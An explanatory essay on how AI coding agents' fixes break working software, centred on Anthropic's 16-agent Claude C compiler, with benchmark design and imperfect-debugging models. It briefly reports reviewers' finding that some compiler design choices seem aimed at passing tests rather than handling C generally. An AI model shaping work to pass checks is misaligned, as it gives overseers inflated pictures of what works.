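# Can AI agents keep extending a software project once fixes start breaking what already works?

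## How a repair can break working software

A coding agent is an AI language model that edits a project's files, runs the program and its tests, and reports back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Most people give an agent one job at a time and look over the result, but some now leave agents alone to build whole programs. In February 2026, working almost unaided, sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. Progress then stalled, and the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that new features and bug fixes "frequently broke existing functionality".

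The parts of a program depend on one another, so a correct repair in one place can break something elsewhere that nobody meant to change. Human programmers know this problem well, but agents face it under unusual conditions that come from how they work.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives it tools, files, tests and its next task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model can reply with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model replies with a message to the user instead of a tool call.

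Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the agent typically handles the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. If the user wants, it also commits the change, recording it in the project's history. It then moves on to the next task.

This loop doesn't guarantee that the work is right. It ends when the model writes a closing message, and that message can be wrong. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a stricter mode that users can choose, in which a second model checks a stated condition whenever the agent tries to stop. It sends the agent back to work until the condition holds or a set number of attempts runs out. The check still covers only what the condition specifies.

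The other unusual condition is the agent's limited memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text in one call, known as its context window. When a long session approaches the limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, though the agent can still read the code, the commit history and any notes from earlier sessions. Claude Code loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own memory file.

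This problem has eased a little. In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness that had to regularly clear Sonnet 4.5's context window and brief a fresh agent in writing, because the model rushed to finish when it estimated that the window was nearly full. With the later Opus 4.5, the engineers dropped these resets and ran a whole build as one continuous session, with automatic summaries. But a project that lasts for months will outlast any session, so an agent may well come across a function it wrote thirty sessions earlier and have no record of why it wrote it that way.

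### One function, two features

For example, an online shop might have a function named `total` that adds up the prices in a basket. The checkout page displays this total, and the delivery rule waives the delivery fee if the total is 50 euros or more. All prices are before tax, which is 20% on toys and zero on books.

Suppose a customer complains that the checkout page leaves out the tax. The agent traces the problem to `total`, changes it to add the tax, runs the checkout tests, which pass, and commits the change. This fixes the complaint, but a basket of toys worth 45 euros now comes to 54, so it wrongly qualifies for free delivery. Nobody edited the delivery rule, but the total it receives now includes tax.

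A week later the owner notices the missing fees. In a new session, with no memory of the tax repair, the agent raises the free-delivery threshold from 50 to 60 euros, and toy orders are charged correctly again. But an order of untaxed books worth 55 euros, which used to qualify for free delivery, now incurs a fee.

| State of the program | Toys, 45 euros before tax | Books, 55 euros, untaxed |
| --- | --- | --- |
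| Original | Page shows 45 (wrong); delivery charged | Page shows 55; delivery free |
| After the tax repair | Page shows 54; delivery free (wrong) | Page shows 55; delivery free |
| After the threshold repair | Page shows 54; delivery charged | Page shows 55; delivery charged (wrong) |

Each repair fulfilled its request, but after two of them the shop has as many faults as before. A sound repair would have left `total` alone and put the tax into a separate function for the checkout page. That would have been no harder to write, and the agent only had to find out that the delivery rule also uses `total` and depends on the sum before tax.

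When a change breaks something that worked before, programmers call the failure a regression. The usual defence is a regression test, which they rerun after each change to check that the old behaviour still holds. For the delivery rule, the test could be two lines long, one to fill a basket with 45 euros' worth of toys and one to check that the shop charges for delivery.

A test helps only if somebody runs it, so many projects add a merge gate, an automatic check that rejects a change if tests fail. Developers often call this continuous integration. A merge gate would have kept the tax repair out of the shared code, but only if it ran the delivery test. The agent would then have had the name of a failing test to start from.

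Even when a project has plenty of tests, someone has to choose which ones an agent runs as it works. According to *TDAD* (2026), which presents a tool for making that choice, running every test takes too long in a large codebase, while running only the tests near the edited files misses indirect dependencies. The shop has the second problem, because the tests nearest to the checkout page are checkout tests, and all of them pass.

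### Two kinds of grading test

Researchers grade agents with hidden tests, which the agents never see and so cannot tailor their work to. A silent miss occurs when an agent reports that its work is done but the work fails these tests.

The standard way to build hidden tests starts from a repair that human developers made. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes this method for SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The graders compare the project's test results before and after the human repair. Tests that fail before the repair and pass after it, called fail-to-pass tests, show whether a change solves the reported problem. Tests that pass both times, called pass-to-pass tests, show whether a change has left the rest of the program intact. The agent receives the problem report and the code, and its change succeeds only if it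 passes both sets of tests.

In the shop example, a fail-to-pass test for the tax complaint would check that 45 euros' worth of toys shows as 54 euros at checkout. The delivery tests would be pass-to-pass. The tax repair passes the tax test but fails one of the delivery tests, so a grader would mark it as a failure, just as if the agent had failed to add the tax at all.

A single score therefore doesn't show whether a change broke something that already worked. *TDAD* notes that SWE-bench already collects the data needed to count broken tests, and argues that this count gets far less attention than the share of problems solved. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on one numerical-computing framework, sorts failed changes by whether an existing test broke and by how many of the agent's own new tests passed. Codex 5.5 had 19 failures in which all of its new tests passed but an existing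 test broke, more than any other agent. For longer projects, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives an agent twenty requests in a row and reruns the hidden tests of all earlier requests after each one, so the agent has more to keep intact as the program grows.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. One SWE-bench task is to fix a reported bug in which the scikit-learn library ignores an option called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the code warns that the option is deprecated, in the exact words that the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions, though the rule was strict and one of three reviewers was enough to flag a task. So some failures on fail-to-pass tests are caused by faulty tests. With pass-to-pass tests, I would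 worry more about missed damage. They detect damage only to behaviour that some developer wrote a test for, so a count of broken tests will tend to understate the harm.

### Why interactions outgrow the code

Telephone engineers ran into the shop's problem decades ago. When a line is busy, call waiting plays a beep and call forwarding sends the caller elsewhere. Each works alone, but somebody has to decide what happens when a customer has both. Pamela Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* defines a feature interaction as a way in which features "modify or influence another feature" in the behaviour of the whole system. It explains that features are popular because they are easy to add, but that their interactions are hard to understand because they are implicit.

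A project with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features that could interact, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten features form 45 pairs, a hundred form 4,950, and a thousand form 499,500. Adding a 101st feature creates a hundred new pairs, even though it adds only one feature's worth of code.

The number of larger groups grows even faster, and a hundred features form 161,700 groups of three. Millet, Day and Joyce (2018), writing about machines such as cars with electronics from many suppliers, describe "a combinatorial explosion in the number of feature combinations". In practice, pairs seem to cause most of the problems. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (2021) cites earlier findings that interactions between two features are the most common, and that an interaction among three hardly ever occurs without also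 showing up in some pair. Carlini's compiler also had pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

These are only possible interactions, and most pairs of features in a real program have nothing to do with each other. If programmers divide the code so well that each feature shares anything with only five others, a hundred features have 250 pairs that can go wrong and a thousand have 2,500, so the number of risky pairs grows in proportion to the number of features. How fast the danger grows therefore depends a good deal on how programmers arrange the code. Millet and colleagues use experts' knowledge to deduce why particular features will not interact, which shortens the list of combinations to examine.

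Each pair doesn't need its own test, either. The delivery test with the toys would catch the tax repair, as well as a faulty discount code or a rounding error that pushed the same basket over the threshold, because it checks the result regardless of the cause. But it checks only that basket, so it would have passed the threshold repair that overcharged the buyer of books.

### Two ways for a project to stop growing

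A project can stop growing because the agent cannot write the next feature. If the shop's owner asks for fraud detection and no attempt works, the fail-to-pass tests for that feature keep failing while the old tests keep passing.

Progress can also stop because each addition breaks as much working behaviour as it adds. The agent writes the fraud detection and the new tests pass, but about as much stops working elsewhere in the shop's software. The agent may be as good at writing a single feature as it was on the first day, but the program is now larger and has more that can break. Repairing the damage may not help, because repairs can introduce new faults.

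The question is whether agents can keep adding more working behaviour than they break as a program grows. If they no longer can beyond some size, the next question is whether the cause is the particular model, set of tests and budget, or unattended development itself.

The answer matters to forecasters of AI progress because many of them measure ability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, a researcher at METR (an organisation that measures what AI systems can do) doubts that agents can fully handle large software projects by splitting them into shorter tasks. Most projects of many person-months look like bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If that were strictly true, agents that consistently managed 80-hour tasks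 could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it. One reason for the researcher's doubt is that people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that a task list can't capture. The researcher also suspects that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

The bundle argument also depends on finished pieces continuing to work. If agents stall because the next piece is too hard, measurements on single tasks are a fair guide to progress, and the project should start growing again once a model's time horizon covers that piece. If they stall because their additions break as much as they add, the same measurements can mislead in both directions. A model might complete every 80-hour piece without improving the project overall, or a stricter merge gate might get the project growing again without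 a new model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts very fast growth in task length where agents can easily spot their own mistakes and keep recovering from them, but an agent has no easy way to spot a regression that none of its tests reveals.

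## The C compiler that sixteen Claude agents built, and where it stalled

Carlini had already given the compiler task to earlier models in Anthropic's Claude 4 series. The agents had to write the compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust, with only Rust's standard library and no internet access. It had to be compatible with the long-established free compiler GCC, produce optimised code for several kinds of processor, and compile the Linux kernel. Carlini made some design decisions in advance but left the agents to work out how to implement them.

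Compilers are a demanding test. Most applications can tolerate bugs, but one wrong step in a compiler can silently produce faulty programs for everyone who uses it, as Chris Lattner points out in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner started the compiler project LLVM and built its C compiler, Clang.

### The loop and the lock files

The harness was a few lines of shell script that started a Claude Code session with a fixed prompt, waited for it to finish, and started another, in an endless loop. Claude's instructions in the prompt were to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and carry on until the compiler was perfect. Claude had no way to declare the job done, although one agent accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down the program that ran it.

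Sixteen agents worked at the same time, each in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. An agent copied the shared code into its container, made its changes, merged in the others' latest changes, and sent the result back. The agents' edits often conflicted, but Carlini found that Claude could resolve the conflicts.

The harness had each agent claim a job by putting a small text file in a folder named `current_tasks`, so that two agents wouldn't do the same work. One agent might create `parse_if_statement.txt` while another created `codegen_function_definition.txt`. If two tried to claim the same job, the version-control system Git forced the second to pick another. An agent removed its file after sending back its work.

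The agents could communicate only through these shared files. No agent assigned work or managed the overall goals, and each one usually picked what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. The agents also kept progress notes for later sessions.

Some agents had special roles. One merged duplicate code, because Claude often wrote new versions of functions the compiler already had. Another made the compiler faster, and a third worked on the efficiency of the compiled programs. A fourth criticised the design from a Rust developer's viewpoint and restructured the code, and a fifth wrote documentation.

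Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He looked for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, and added tests for the kinds of mistakes he saw Claude make. Left alone, Claude would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could tell whether a change had broken anything in its sample.

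The fast option saved time but made it harder for an agent to notice what it had broken. With a 10% sample, an agent whose change breaks one test has a 10% chance of seeing the failure. If the change breaks ten tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Sixteen independent 10% samples together cover about 81% of the tests, so another agent will probably run into the failure, but it then has to work out which of many recent changes caused it. Carlini doesn't report how often the agents used the fast option.

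### What two weeks of work produced

The run with Opus 4.6 took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The model read 2 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and generated 140 million, for just under $20,000. In an average session, it read about a million tokens and generated 70,000, at a cost of about $10. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, so the model generated about 1,400 tokens per line. A line of code rarely takes more than a few dozen tokens, so nearly all the output was something other than the final program, such as reasoning, commands and code that the agents later replaced.

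The compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It can also compile the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture test" suite.

Earlier models got stuck much sooner. According to Carlini, the Opus 4 models before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but it still couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 got stuck later, after it had compiled Linux. This comparison is informal. Carlini gives no scores or budgets for the earlier attempts and doesn't say whether they had the same tests and harness, so some of the improvement may be due to his own work.

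### Sixteen agents and one bug

While hundreds of tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could pick a different one. After the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent took on a different small open-source project, such as the database SQLite or the scripting language Lua.

This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' changes. The lock files kept agents from taking a job that another had claimed, but they couldn't divide one job among sixteen agents.

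Overwriting can also bring back old faults. Suppose two agents fix the same bug, but only the first agent's fix covers a rare case. If the second agent keeps its own version when it merges the code, the rare case fails again, even though both fixes improved on the original code. Carlini got the agents making progress again by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler, so that the agents could look for different bugs in different files.

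### The limitations that remained

When Carlini wrote his post, the compiler lacked a reliable assembler, which turns a compiler's output into machine code, and a reliable linker, which joins the pieces into a program, and the demonstration used GCC's. The compiler built many projects, but not all. With all optimisations on, it produced less efficient programs than GCC did with all optimisations off. Carlini judged the compiler's Rust code reasonable, but nowhere near what an expert would write.

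The most persistent problem was compiling the first part of Linux that runs on an x86 machine. x86 processors start in an old 16-bit mode, so Linux needs startup code for that mode, which it limits to 32 KB. Claude's compiler could generate correct 16-bit code by adding prefix bytes that change how the processor reads an instruction, but the result was over 60 KB. The agents never got it under the limit, so the compiler passes the startup code to GCC instead, which Carlini calls cheating. For ARM and RISC-V, Claude's compiler compiles all of Linux itself.

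Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations but "wasn't fully successful". He concluded that the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities", and he reports the frequent breakage at this point.

The oversized startup code appears to be a feature the agents couldn't write, which would have been a problem even if their fixes had never broken anything. But the two problems may be connected. Making a compiler's output smaller often requires changing how it generates code in general, which affects every program it compiles, so an attempt to get under 32 KB could easily have broken programs that used to compile correctly. Carlini doesn't say whether this happened.

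At least one limitation, the lack of a working assembler and linker, seems to have disappeared quickly. Carlini had said that Claude would keep pushing changes in the days after the post. Three days after the post, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) already described the compiler as having its own assembler and linker. By April the project's README, Anthropic's *CCC*, listed both as the default for every supported processor and reported that PostgreSQL, compiled with them, passed all 237 of its regression tests. Claude wrote the README except for one paragraph, in which a human warns that the documentation may be wrong. If it is right, Opus 4.6 finished two substantial tools around the time its creators thought it was nearing its limits. The README still offers an option to use GCC for the 16-bit startup code.

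By April the repository had 3,982 commits, about two for each session in the original run. No published account shows how many were made after the post, or whether later work removed the remaining limitations.

### Whether the merge gate stopped the breakage

In his advice on testing, Carlini writes that near the end of the project, Claude began to break existing functionality with each new feature. He responded with a merge gate and stricter enforcement. He also mentions the breakage among the compiler's limitations. He gives no date in either place, and no count of broken tests before or after the gate.

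Both passages may describe the same episode, in which case the gate may have worked and the agents may have stalled for another reason, such as the bulky startup code. But the later passage comes right after he describes trying and failing to fix the remaining limitations, and he probably made those attempts in the last days of the project. The breakage is therefore somewhat more likely to have continued after he installed the gate, though his account doesn't confirm this.

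Continued breakage could also mean that the gate rejected the harmful changes, so the compiler kept working but the agents wasted their sessions. Or it could mean that the changes broke things the gate didn't test, so the damage entered the shared code. Wider tests would help with this hidden damage, but they would do little for an agent whose changes the gate keeps rejecting, because it already knows what it broke and still can't find a change that works.

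Somebody could answer part of this from the commit history by rebuilding the compiler at each commit, running the same tests on every version, and counting how many tests went from passing to failing before and after the gate was added. But the shared history wouldn't include changes that the gate blocked or damage that an agent repaired before committing.

That missing part may be large. In *TinyMonOS*, Martin Monperrus (2026) had one agent running Claude Sonnet 5 write a small operating system and the compiler that builds it, and kept the complete transcript. The transcript shows 113 defects in the system, but the commit messages reported only 59 of them. The agent had found and fixed the other 54 between commits.

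### Two reviews of the code

Lattner read the compiler's repository and found a sound, conventional design. The first major commit set up the basic architecture, following the structure that universities teach and that LLVM and GCC use. He compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, before years of refinement. He also admired the design documents for the compiler's main parts.

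Lattner objects that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C in general. Lattner takes the most serious flaw as a sign that the compiler won't cope well with programs outside its test suite, and the project's bug reports appear to confirm this. Lattner also found nothing new in the design. On this view, current models are good at assembling known techniques when they can measure success, and weaker when a problem needs a new abstraction that no existing test describes.

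Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers and a sentence-by-sentence book on the C standard, spent a few hours examining the compiler's code for *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* on Shape of Code. Jones counted 106,000 lines in 351 files and found them surprisingly well organised. Jones suspected that Claude had copied pieces of existing compilers, but searches for some of the comments found no matches. That doesn't rule out Lattner's view that Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, since a translation wouldn't have to keep the comments.

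The compiler handled many obscure C features that Jones tried. Its main weakness was accepting programs that a C compiler has to reject. It allowed arithmetic on a `struct`, which groups several values and can't be added or multiplied, and it allowed the same name to be declared more than once in the same scope. Jones blames the training data, because published code has usually been compiled already and contains few such errors.

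Another explanation is that a compiler can pass the integration tests in Anthropic's repository without ever rejecting a program. Each test compiles a program, runs it and compares its output with the expected output. Jones points to a free collection of tests for 80 of the standard's rules that would have exposed the problem.

Jones also found code for a standard optimisation that avoids calculating the same expression twice, but the compiler didn't apply it to the few programs Jones tried. A program without this optimisation still gives the right answer, only more slowly, so again a test that checks only the output would miss the problem.

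### Compilers that later models wrote

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the task with a newer Claude model. In the nearest comparison, *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also had agents write a C compiler in Rust from an empty repository. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, and a hierarchical harness. Manager agents divided the work by folder, wrote down what each part had to provide to the others, and reviewed each change before it entered the shared version.

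| | Carlini | Huang and colleagues | Monperrus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Organisation | 16 agents, no coordinator | Managers and workers | One agent |
| Size | About 100,000 lines | 219,676 lines of Rust | 6,430 lines, including assembler and linker |
| Time | Two weeks | 123.4 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Model cost | Just under $20,000 | $44.38 | Not reported |
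| Kernel compiled | Linux 6.9 | None | Its own, about 5,000 lines |

The compiler by Huang and colleagues passed all 220 cases in one standard suite and 32 of 36 in another. At first it passed 61 of 100 randomly generated programs. Repairs raised this to 93, and the other seven timed out under both this compiler and Clang. All 93 still passed after a later revision. But these agents never had to make their compiler build the Linux kernel, the stage at which Carlini's agents got in each other's way, and they didn't attempt the kernel's 16-bit startup code.

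The same study offers better evidence on whether a compiler of about 100,000 lines is too big for agents to extend. Edwards (2026), in *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, interpreted Carlini's stall as a practical limit of about that size for the models of the time. Huang and colleagues took a separate compiler of 105,420 lines, built by another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, and gave identical copies to new GLM 5.2 agents and to DeepSeek agents. Neither group had any record of the original conversations, but both extended the compiler. GLM's version ended up passing 1,445 of 1,448 cases from an LLVM test suite, and DeepSeek's passed all 1,820.

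The final scores are weak evidence of which model did better, because each group changed its list of test cases during the work. DeepSeek's agents cut theirs from 1,870 to 1,820 for documented reasons such as unsupported features and faulty reference outputs. The scores also don't show how often either group broke something before repairing it. Still, both groups made further progress on a compiler that was already as large as Carlini's.

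Monperrus's compiler is much smaller than Carlini's and handles only a dialect of C, and the agent adapted the kernel to that dialect. But it goes further in one respect, because the agent's own tools build everything from the first startup code onwards. The agent used GCC once, to compile the first version of its tools. Those tools then compiled their own source code, and each new version compiled it again until two successive versions were identical byte for byte. The agent wrote the 16-bit startup code directly in assembly language, so it never had to fit compiled C into Linux's 32 KB limit.

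### Why progress may have stopped

Carlini attributes the stall to the model's ability, and the progress from one Opus model to the next supports this. The most direct check would be to give the stalled repository to a newer model with the same tests and budget. In a smaller experiment, John Regehr (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex fix 11 bugs that random tests had exposed in Claude's compiler, after which the tests found no more wrong results. Regehr gave the model a very short program showing each bug, so it had much more help than Carlini's agents. He also doesn't report whether the repaired compiler could still build Linux.

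Those repairs count against the idea that poor design had made the code impossible to fix, as do the reviews by Lattner and Jones, who both found it well structured. The duplicate code is a better reason to suspect the design. If the same calculation exists in three places, an agent that corrects one leaves the other two wrong. If it merges all three, it may break a caller that relied on a difference between them. Carlini had an agent working on duplicates throughout but doesn't say how many remained.

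Gaps in the tests almost certainly caused some of the harm. Lattner and Jones both found faults that the tests had missed, and agents using the fast option skipped at least nine tests in ten. Monperrus found that tests of the compiler, assembler and linker revealed 11 defects, while booting the whole machine or comparing successive versions of the tools revealed 18. But Carlini's agents already had a demanding whole-system test in the Linux kernel. They also knew that their startup code was too big, and better tests wouldn't have shown them how to shrink it.

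The agents lost time at the kernel stage because they weren't coordinated. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) describes a related problem in much smaller projects, where agents writing files in parallel often made different assumptions about the type of data the files would exchange. Writing in parallel cost 60% more than writing the files one after another and raised the pass rate by only 3.2%. Claude Code's own agent teams were faster but unreliable. On a project of 2,805 lines, they passed an average of 16 tests out of 375, compared with 59 for sequential work. On a smaller project they passed more tests than sequential work did, but their results varied greatly from run to run.

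Newer models may handle parallel work better. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), Opus 5.5 built software projects either alone or with helper agents. On ten tasks from the ProgramBench benchmark, the helpers raised the average score from 90.7 to 95.5, at 3.1 times the cost. On ten tasks from another benchmark, NL2Repo, they lowered it from 94.4 to 90.5, but a single task accounted for the difference. With one run per task and setup, the results give little reason to think that parallel work by itself makes agents stall. The projects were also new, so the agents had no large body of old behaviour to preserve.

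The budget is the hardest cause to judge, because Carlini doesn't show how progress changed as spending grew. He also doesn't say that the money ran out. Spending is a poor measure of the amount of work when models differ so much in price, as the $44.38 compiler shows.

Jones illustrates in Shape of Code why a project of this size needs repairs. If each of the 351 files had an independent 90% chance of being correct when the model first wrote it, the chance that all of them were correct would be 0.9<sup>351</sup>, less than one in ten quadrillion. At 99% per file, it would still be only 2.9%. The agents therefore had to make most of their progress by finding and fixing faults, and paying for more sessions would have helped only if the average repair removed more faults than it introduced.

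## When repairs add as many faults as they remove

If a program has 100 faults, and each accepted repair removes one fault and adds 0.2 new ones on average, the first 100 repairs leave 20 new faults. Repairing those adds 4 more, repairing the 4 adds 0.8, and so on, for a total of 100 + 20 + 4 + 0.8 + … = 125 repairs.

If *r* is the average number of faults added per fix, clearing *D* faults takes *D*/(1 − *r*) repairs, provided *r* is below 1. Clearing 100 faults takes 200 repairs at *r* = 0.5 and 1,000 at *r* = 0.9. At *r* = 1, the average repair adds one fault for each one it removes, so the backlog stays the same however long the agents work, and above 1 the backlog grows.

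The number of repairs needed rises steeply near the threshold. Raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.25 adds only 8 repairs, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 1,000. A slight decline in repair quality can therefore make progress appear to stall suddenly.

Agents that are still building a program also have to repair the faults that each new feature introduces. Suppose a feature takes one session to write and introduces two faults, and each repair takes one session and adds *r* new faults on average. Writing the feature and repairing all the resulting faults then takes an average of 3.5 sessions at *r* = 0.2, 5 at 0.5, and 21 at 0.9. In the same number of sessions, agents finish a sixth as many features at 0.9 as at 0.2, even if they are just as good at writing them.

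Researchers who model software reliability have long used the same formula under the name "imperfect debugging". *Effect of Introduction of Fault and Imperfect Debugging on Release Time* (Kapur, Gupta and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes repairs that leave the fault in place from repairs that remove it but add new ones. If each repair works with probability *p* and otherwise changes nothing, a program with *a* faults fails *a*/*p* times on average before all of them are removed. This is *D*/(1 − *r*) with *a* = *D* and *p* = 1 − *r*, so a repair that changes nothing sets a project back as much as one that replaces one fault with another.

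Kapur and colleagues also account for the cost of careful repairs, by assuming that testing costs rise without limit as *p* approaches 1. In their example with about 142 faults and a fixed release date, the total cost was lowest at *p* = 0.85 among the values they tried. The optimum depends on the cost curve they chose, but a team with a limited budget may well do best to tolerate some bad repairs.

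### What a merge gate changes

Suppose 60% of an agent's changes are bad, meaning that each repairs the intended fault but adds two others. Without a merge gate, the average number of new faults per change, *r*, is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the backlog grows.

If a gate rejects 80% of the bad changes and none of the good ones, then out of 100 attempts, all 40 good changes and 12 of the 60 bad ones reach the shared code. Together, these 52 repairs add 24 faults, so *r* falls to 24/52, or about 0.46. Clearing 100 faults then takes about 186 accepted repairs. Since the gate accepts only 52% of attempts, the agent has to make about 357 attempts.

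In general, if a share *q* of changes are bad, each bad change adds *b* faults, and the gate catches a share *c* of the bad changes, then

*r* = *bq*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *qc*),

and each accepted repair takes 1/(1 − *qc*) attempts on average. With *q* = 0.6 and *b* = 2, even a gate that catches just over a third of the bad changes brings *r* below 1.

The next table shows how many attempts it takes to clear 100 faults as the share of bad changes rises, again with two faults per bad change.

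| Share of changes that are bad | No gate | Gate that catches 80% | Gate that catches all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 250 | 156 | 143 |
| 60% | Never | 357 | 250 |
| 90% | Never | Never | 1,000 |
| 99% | Never | Never | 10,000 |

A gate that catches 80% of bad changes is enough when 60% of changes are bad, but not when 90% are. A perfect gate keeps *r* at zero in every row, so the program never gets worse. But when 99% of changes are bad, the agent needs 100 attempts for each accepted repair. At $10 per attempt, roughly the average cost of a session in Carlini's compiler project, clearing the backlog would cost $100,000. Most teams would run out of money or patience first, so in practice the project would stall even though the gate stops breakage from spreading.

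To get the project moving again, the agent has to make more good changes, which may take a better model, a clearer design or smaller tasks.

### A series of requests without repairs

Some benchmarks give agents a series of requests and then check whether the final code passes every hidden test. If an agent has probability *p* of getting each request right without breaking earlier work, and never goes back to repair its mistakes, it completes a series of *n* requests with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. It would complete 20 requests 36% of the time if *p* is 95%, and 82% of the time if *p* is 99%.

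This share, the chain completion, can make an agent look worse than it is. At 95% per request, the agent gets an average of one request in 20 wrong. If each wrong request leaves one fault and *r* is 0.5, an average of two repairs per series would remove all the faults. Low chain completion therefore shows that somebody needs to find and repair the mistakes, but not that the project has reached the point where repairs stop helping.

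### How often human repairs go wrong

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's 1960s mainframe operating system OS/360, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) that a repair has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing another defect. If each bad repair adds one fault, *r* is between 0.2 and 0.5. Brooks gives no data for this estimate, but he gives two reasons why repairs introduce defects. First, a fault shows up as a local failure even when its causes and effects reach across the system, so a quick repair deals only with the local part. Second, the person making the repair usually didn't write the code. Both reasons also apply to agents because their memory is limited.

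Field studies support the lower part of Brooks's range. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined repairs to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled repairs to bugs found after release were incorrect. Of the repairs to concurrency bugs, which involve several processes running at once, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect repairs. Incorrect repairs can include ones that fail to fix the original bug as well as ones that add a new bug, but the imperfect-debugging models treat both as equally harmful.

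The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a lower estimate by Capers Jones, that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect. The figure has exceeded 20% in very complex, badly structured programs, so it can depend heavily on the condition of the code.

At the high end, Purushothaman and Perry concluded in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution* that roughly 40% of bug fixes in a large telephone-switching system introduced more bugs. They counted a fix as faulty if a later bug fix changed the same lines. The 40% is probably too high, because the later fix might have removed an older fault and because the figure appears to come from a chart that includes only lines developers changed again. However, the method misses faults that a fix caused elsewhere in the code. They estimated a less than 4% chance that a one-line change of any kind would introduce an error.

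The lowest figure, 3.9%, comes from Linux. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) linked 1,579 reported regressions to the changes that caused or fixed them. Of the 1,542 changes that fixed a regression, 60 introduced another one in the data. The figure is roughly a lower bound, because it excludes regressions that nobody reported or traced to their cause.

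Xiao and colleagues describe a chain of bad repairs in Linux. A change meant to work around faulty firmware made some computers with Intel graphics crash. The repair worked on two families of chips but misread the memory size on a third, and the repair for that caused another regression. Developers took 290 days to clear all three regressions, and one of them wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". A bug on such a chain took 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated regression in the Linux version where the researchers compared them.

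If each bad repair adds one fault, *r* is between about 0.04 and 0.5 in these human estimates, so human programmers usually seem to work well below the threshold. Clearing 100 faults would then take them between 104 and 200 repairs.

### How a growing program can stall below the threshold

A project can stall even if *r* stays below 1. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) showed this with two simple models, both of which assume that a team divides a fixed number of working hours between repairs and growth.

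In the first model, the program grows at a rate proportional to 1 − *r* and can keep growing forever. The second model also assumes that a larger program generates more errors simply because of its size. Growth then slows and eventually stops at a critical size.

Suppose a team has 1,000 working hours a month, each repair takes 5 hours, and *r* is 0.5. Suppose also that each module, or separate part of the program, produces 0.1 new faults a month. At 1,000 modules, 100 new faults appear each month, and clearing them takes 200 repairs, which use up all 1,000 hours. If *r* were 0.9, the team could maintain only 200 modules.

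Doubling the hours doubles the critical size, so the size at which a team of agents stalls may depend on its budget as well as on its model and tests. Belady and Lehman also warn that if the team later shrinks, the program may be larger than the remaining workers can maintain, so its errors keep accumulating.

Their evidence came from 21 releases of OS/360. The curve they fitted implies that developers handled about 14% of the modules for the first of these releases and about 62% for the twentieth. Releases that grew the system by much more than 400 modules led to problems such as an unplanned clean-up release, missed schedules and a split into separate systems. The team handled about eleven modules a day throughout, despite better tools and more experience.

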